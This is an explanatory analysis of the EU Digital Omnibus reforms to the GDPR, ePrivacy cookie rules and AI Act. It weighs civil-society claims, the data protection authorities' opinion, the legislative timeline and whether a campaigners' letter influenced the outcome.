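The ePrivacy consent rule already has two exceptions. A website does not need consent for what is technically necessary to transmit a communication, or to provide a service the user has requested. For example, an online shop can remember what is in a basket without asking, but it needs consent for an advertising cookie.

For personal data, the November proposal would have moved this rule into the GDPR as a new Article 88a. It kept both exceptions and added two more, for measuring a site's own audience and for security. EU or national law could also have allowed access to a device for public-interest reasons. The leaked draft had also contained new grounds for reading devices, so the signatories correctly anticipated the direction of the proposal on this point.

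Governments decided to leave the rule in the ePrivacy Directive, but their list of exceptions is longer than the Commission's. It adds audience measurement by media services and the measurement of contextual advertising, which is matched to the page rather than the reader. To qualify for an exception, a site measuring its own audience must keep the results anonymous and aggregated, and may not share the data or combine it with other data. A company that tracks people across websites would still need their consent.

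The rule would therefore be weaker. But neither text supports the signatories' prediction that people's phones, cars and smart homes would become "a lot easier" to control, because counting visitors does not let a company control a device. The greater risk is that companies stretch the exceptions. EDRi imagined a company recording which of its messaging app's notifications people open and calling this a security measure. The company would struggle to defend that before a regulator, but without a consent request, users might not notice the recording.

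The signatories cited the Databroker Files, an investigation by netzpolitik.org, Le Monde, L'Echo and other media. Many phone apps collect location data for advertising, and brokers buy and resell it. Even without names, the records can point to an official, for example when a phone spends its nights at one address and its working days in a Commission building. The signatories wrote that such data "has been used to spy on EU officials". The journalists demonstrated a serious risk that anyone who bought the data could do this, but they did not prove that a foreign service had done so.

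The investigation also does not establish that the signatories were right. EDRi later argued that weakening the ePrivacy rules to allow such practices under legitimate interest would legalise the trade, but its summary of the November proposal lists no general legitimate interest exception for reading data from devices. Selling location histories does not fall under the exceptions for audience measurement, security or services that users request, so an app would still need consent to collect data for that purpose. The new definition of personal data posed a more plausible threat, because a broker could have argued that it could not identify the people behind the records.

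One part of the package would have helped people refuse tracking. Under Article 88b, they could have set a preference once, for example in their browser, and websites would have had to respect it. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the setting. EDRi called this good news with caveats, mainly that media outlets could ignore the preference and keep showing their own consent banners. It later advised governments to accept the proposal if they kept it within the ePrivacy rules and removed such exemptions.

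Governments deleted it instead. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. People would also be able to refuse with one click. These rules would reduce repeated requests from the same site, but people would still have to refuse tracking on each site separately. The result is awkward for the coalition because the signatories had asked the Commission not to reopen the ePrivacy framework at all, and the Council kept the framework but removed the one change that many of them liked.

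### What did the data protection authorities think?

The EDPB and EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the Data Omnibus on 11 February 2026. It is a useful check on the signatories' claims because the authorities apply these laws and assessed each proposal separately. But the EDPS is not entirely neutral on the case law, since it was a party to *EDPS v SRB*.

The authorities agreed with the critics about the definition of personal data. They urged lawmakers not to adopt the proposed change, which they said went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow what the GDPR protects. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data is no longer personal.

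They were more favourable to other parts, supporting proposals to have companies report only high-risk data breaches and to give them longer to do so. They also backed the aim of reducing cookie banners through automatic signals. According to the web analytics company SealMetrics, they accepted legitimate interest as a ground for developing AI but wanted stronger safeguards. Their concerns included large-scale collection of data from websites, people's ability to object effectively, and the protection of children.

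The opinion therefore supports the signatories' most serious objection to the GDPR changes but not their demand to stop the whole reform. On AI, the authorities were closer to the Commission than to EDRi, which wanted Article 88c deleted.

### When could the Data Omnibus become law?

Governments had expected to agree on their position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, the industry association AAVIT reported. National ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then approved a revised text on 21 October.

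Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Parliament was due to adopt its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

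That date now looks uncertain. In early December 2026, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Even after Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the new exceptions to the cookie rules may not apply everywhere until 2029 or later, because the Council position gives governments 24 months to write them into national law.

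## How did EU institutions respond, and did the letter change the outcome?

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus six days after the signatories asked it to stop, and it does not appear to have replied publicly. Parliament and national governments later changed several provisions the signatories had criticised. The letter may have helped with one or two of those changes, but most have better explanations, above all the influence of the data protection authorities and the many governments that already opposed reopening the GDPR.

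### What was the Commission's case?

The Commission said it was reducing paperwork and leaving people's protection intact. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) said the GDPR amendments would simplify certain rules "without lowering data protection standards". European Newsroom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told reporters Europe had to get rid of "regulatory clutter".

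The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a page of questions and answers, put the savings at up to €5 billion by 2029. The Commission expected about €1.5 billion from sparing some cloud providers the cost of renegotiating old contracts, a change that has little to do with the rights the signatories were defending. It expected the new cookie rules to save businesses more than €800 million a year. But the Jacques Delors Centre noted that the Commission could not calculate the savings from the other GDPR amendments, including the most contested change, the new definition of personal data. The Commission expected only that clearer rules would reduce spending on legal advice.

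The Commission also argued that the package would help the public. Moving the cookie rules into the GDPR would expose companies that access people's devices unlawfully to fines of up to 4 per cent of annual turnover. The signatories had asked for stronger enforcement, so here the Commission was offering something they wanted. Governments have since decided to leave the rules in the ePrivacy Directive, so these fines are now in doubt.

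Large technology companies supported the package but wanted more. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, called for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. Eight months later, companies and trade bodies told POLITICO that the Commission's whole simplification programme was too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained of inertia in the negotiations.

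Other businesses had different worries. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, warned the Commission not to create new advantages for foreign companies that already dominate the market. German industry associations thought the new rules on access to devices would complicate compliance. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, took a middle position, welcoming simplification but warning against lowering the safeguards in the GDPR and the AI Act.

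### Was the process rushed and opaque?

Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally prepares an impact assessment, which compares several options, including leaving the law as it is, and estimates their costs, benefits and effects on fundamental rights. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission published a staff working document instead. The Jacques Delors Centre found that this document estimated savings but not costs.

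The Commission estimated that removing the registration duty for AI systems that providers consider exempt would save each company €100, or €148,500 a year across the EU. It did not estimate the added cost to authorities of finding wrongly classified systems without the registration database. The salaries of two or three extra inspectors could cancel out the saving.

The Commission argued in its defence that the amendments were too targeted and technical to offer real alternatives for comparison. That is hard to accept for the definition of personal data, because governments first deleted the Commission's version and then wrote a different rule on pseudonymised data.

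It was also odd that the Commission proposed to rewrite parts of the GDPR before finishing the review that was supposed to show where the EU's digital rules cause problems. It opened a public consultation for that review, a "digital fitness check" of how the EU's digital laws work together, on the day it published the package. It plans to complete the review in early 2027.

Earlier omnibus packages had attracted similar complaints. The letter links to the website of the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. In a case about the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, the Ombudsman made a preliminary finding that the procedural shortcomings amounted to maladministration. The finding supports the signatories' criticism of the method, but the case was not about the Digital Omnibus.

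The signatories were right that the Commission had rushed the preparation. Their complaint about opacity is also fair, because the Commission's autumn consultation gave no warning of the most important GDPR changes. The secrecy of the draft text is weak evidence of this, since the Commission normally keeps drafts confidential.

Their claim that the Commission *designed* the process to avoid democratic oversight goes further than the evidence. The Commission had said publicly that it wanted a simpler way to assess amendments without unduly delaying legislation, which shows that it wanted speed. An omnibus also does not bypass Parliament. *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that members have tabled 1,840 amendments to the Data Omnibus.

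Lawmakers lacked an official account of the proposal's likely effects. The European Trade Union Institute partly filled this gap with a study of the consequences for workers, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). According to the study, the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. These rights include the right to request personal data, which Uber drivers have used in disputes over working conditions. However, the institute represents one side of the argument, and its study cannot replace an assessment that also examines the benefits.

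The Jacques Delors Centre warned that the missing impact assessment could lead to a court challenge against the new rules. The Court of Justice does not always require a formal assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a restriction on fundamental rights is proportionate. If someone did challenge the rules, companies might have to wait for a judgment to learn whether the "clarified" definition was valid.

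### Was this the biggest rollback in EU history?

The Digital Omnibus can be compared with an earlier rollback, the Data Retention Directive of 2006. Before then, the ePrivacy Directive generally required phone and internet companies to erase or anonymise records of people's communications once they no longer needed them, although governments could make exceptions. The 2006 directive required companies to keep the records for six months to two years so that authorities could use them to investigate serious crime.

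The records showed who had contacted whom, when, and from roughly where, but not the content of calls or messages. If someone phoned an addiction clinic in January, the police could still have access to the record of that call the following winter, even if nobody suspected the caller of anything. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down the directive because it interfered too severely with the rights to privacy and data protection.

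The Data Retention Directive was the more severe rollback because it forced companies to store information about almost everyone who used a phone or the internet. Neither the November proposal nor the Council position requires surveillance on that scale.

The signatories have a better case if size means the number of protections affected. The Data Retention Directive concerned one type of data, whereas the Digital Omnibus reopened rules on personal data, access to devices, automated decisions and high-risk AI. Even by that measure, their claim fits the leaked draft better than the texts lawmakers have since produced. noyb's wording on the day of publication was more defensible. It called the proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years".

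### What did Parliament and governments do?

In Parliament, the Social Democrats (S&D), the liberal group Renew Europe, the Greens/EFA and members of The Left objected to the leaked draft before the Commission published its proposals, as Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan to simplify its digital legislation*. After publication, the S&D, the Greens/EFA and The Left planned to reject the proposals. Renew was divided, and the centre-right European People's Party welcomed them.

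The AI Omnibus nevertheless moved quickly, because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament agreed its position on 26 March and began negotiating with governments the same day. On 16 June it approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The three groups that had planned to reject the original proposals together hold more than 200 seats, so most of their members cannot have voted against the final version. Lawmakers had improved the text by then, but very few were prepared to grant the signatories' request to leave the AI Act unchanged.

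The Data Omnibus has moved much more slowly. After the governments' compromises of February and April 2026, Cyprus, which then held the Council Presidency, presented another version on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, a group led by Germany and Poland blocked a deal, which four or more governments can usually do in the Council if they represent over 35 per cent of the EU's population.

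The delay was not a victory for the coalition. Germany and Poland both resisted in June, but they had started from nearly opposite positions, so their resistance is little evidence of support for the signatories' demands. In 2025, Germany had argued that the plans to simplify the GDPR did not go far enough, while Poland had opposed reopening the regulation, as Stieffatre noted in *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR*. Governments did not agree their position until 21 October.

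### How did the coalition's demands change?

More than 120 organisations had already demanded that the GDPR be left alone in May 2025, before the Digital Omnibus, in a letter coordinated by EDRi, according to Statewatch's *EU business deregulation plans will undermine data protection rights* (2025). After the Commission published its proposal, the campaigners had to persuade Parliament and governments rather than the Commission, and their requests became more specific.

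In December 2025, EDRi asked governments to send the proposal back to the Commission for a proper assessment (EDRi, 2026). This was still a call to stop, and although it gave governments a procedural reason to do so, they continued negotiating.

By June 2026 the campaigners were defending part of the Commission's text. The Good Lobby's *Digital simplification must not become deregulation* (2026) described an open letter to governments from more than 20 organisations. According to EPIC's *Council of the EU must prevent GDPR changes from eroding privacy rights*, the organisations wanted governments to keep the automatic privacy signals for refusing tracking and not to revive provisions that the Council had already deleted.

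In September, 19 digital rights groups urged lawmakers to adopt the Commission's plan for fewer cookie banners. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that they considered it the only real simplification in the package. This departed from the November letter, but it made sense because lawmakers had to vote on individual articles, and a blanket refusal was of little use to them.

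The text published by LDH shows that the anniversary appeal of 19 November 2026 had a wider range of signatories, including academics, companies and private individuals as well as civil society groups and trade unions. They addressed European lawmakers and focused on the Data Omnibus because the AI Omnibus was already law. On 30 November, heise online's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported that a broad European alliance, probably the same one, wanted Parliament and governments to reject the contested parts. This demand was much narrower than the one the 127 organisations made a year earlier.

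### Did the letter change the outcome?

No Commission, Council or Parliament document appears to cite the letter, but campaigners used it to challenge the appointment of a former Meta employee to lead Parliament's work on the package. Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* shows that a February 2026 letter to Parliament repeated the "biggest rollback" warning and mentioned the more than 130 organisations behind it. Transparency International EU had signed the original letter, so this is evidence of coordination among campaigners, not of influence on lawmakers.

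The first possible effect came within days, when the Commission dropped its plan to narrow the definition of sensitive data. The signatories had mentioned people's control over sensitive information only in general terms. In a more precise letter dated 12 November, five Renew members, including the group's chair, singled out the change to Article 9 and asked the Commission to withdraw provisions that conflicted with fundamental rights. The Commission had a stronger reason to listen to them because it usually relies on Renew's votes in Parliament.

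The S&D and the smaller coalition around noyb had already sent their own letters, and BEUC, the consumer federation, raised its concerns separately on 12 November (BEUC, 2025). Because so many objections arrived in the same week, nobody outside the Commission can isolate the effect of one letter.

The evidence that the letter influenced the outcome is strongest on AI registration. The signatories had warned specifically about this issue, and lawmakers kept the duty to register. But the EDPB and EDPS had also recommended keeping it, and the Commission's estimate that removing it would save very little made it easy to defend. The letter may have drawn attention to the problem, but lawmakers had good reasons to keep the duty anyway.

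The timing suggests that the letter was not the main reason governments rejected the proposed change to the definition of personal data. Agence Europe's *Within EU Council, debate on simplifying GDPR only just beginning* reports that many governments had been wary of any change to the GDPR during several months of talks, which a Council paper summarised on 14 November 2025, one day after the letter. Agence Europe's *General Data Protection Regulation European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application* reports that a majority refused to reopen the regulation but would consider specific adjustments. Governments had formed these views before the letter appeared. The EDPB and EDPS criticised the proposed definition on 11 February 2026, and governments deleted it in a compromise dated nine days later. The authorities' opinion is a more likely influence on that decision, although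 it too reached governments that were already sceptical.

The article on AI training was removed in April, while Cyprus held the Presidency, and returned after Ireland took over in July. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a large lobbying campaign by technology companies against data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which published the research, both signed the November letter. Still, the change of Presidency fits the dates better than anything the coalition did. If the signatories helped to remove the article, their success lasted only a few months.

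A decision that closely follows a letter does not necessarily reflect its influence, as the removal of the privacy signals shows. The Good Lobby publicised the June letter on the 16th, and governments removed the signals two days later, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*. The organisations had asked for the opposite. Google had lobbied against the signals, and German industry associations had also criticised them, so the companies' objections prevailed on this point.
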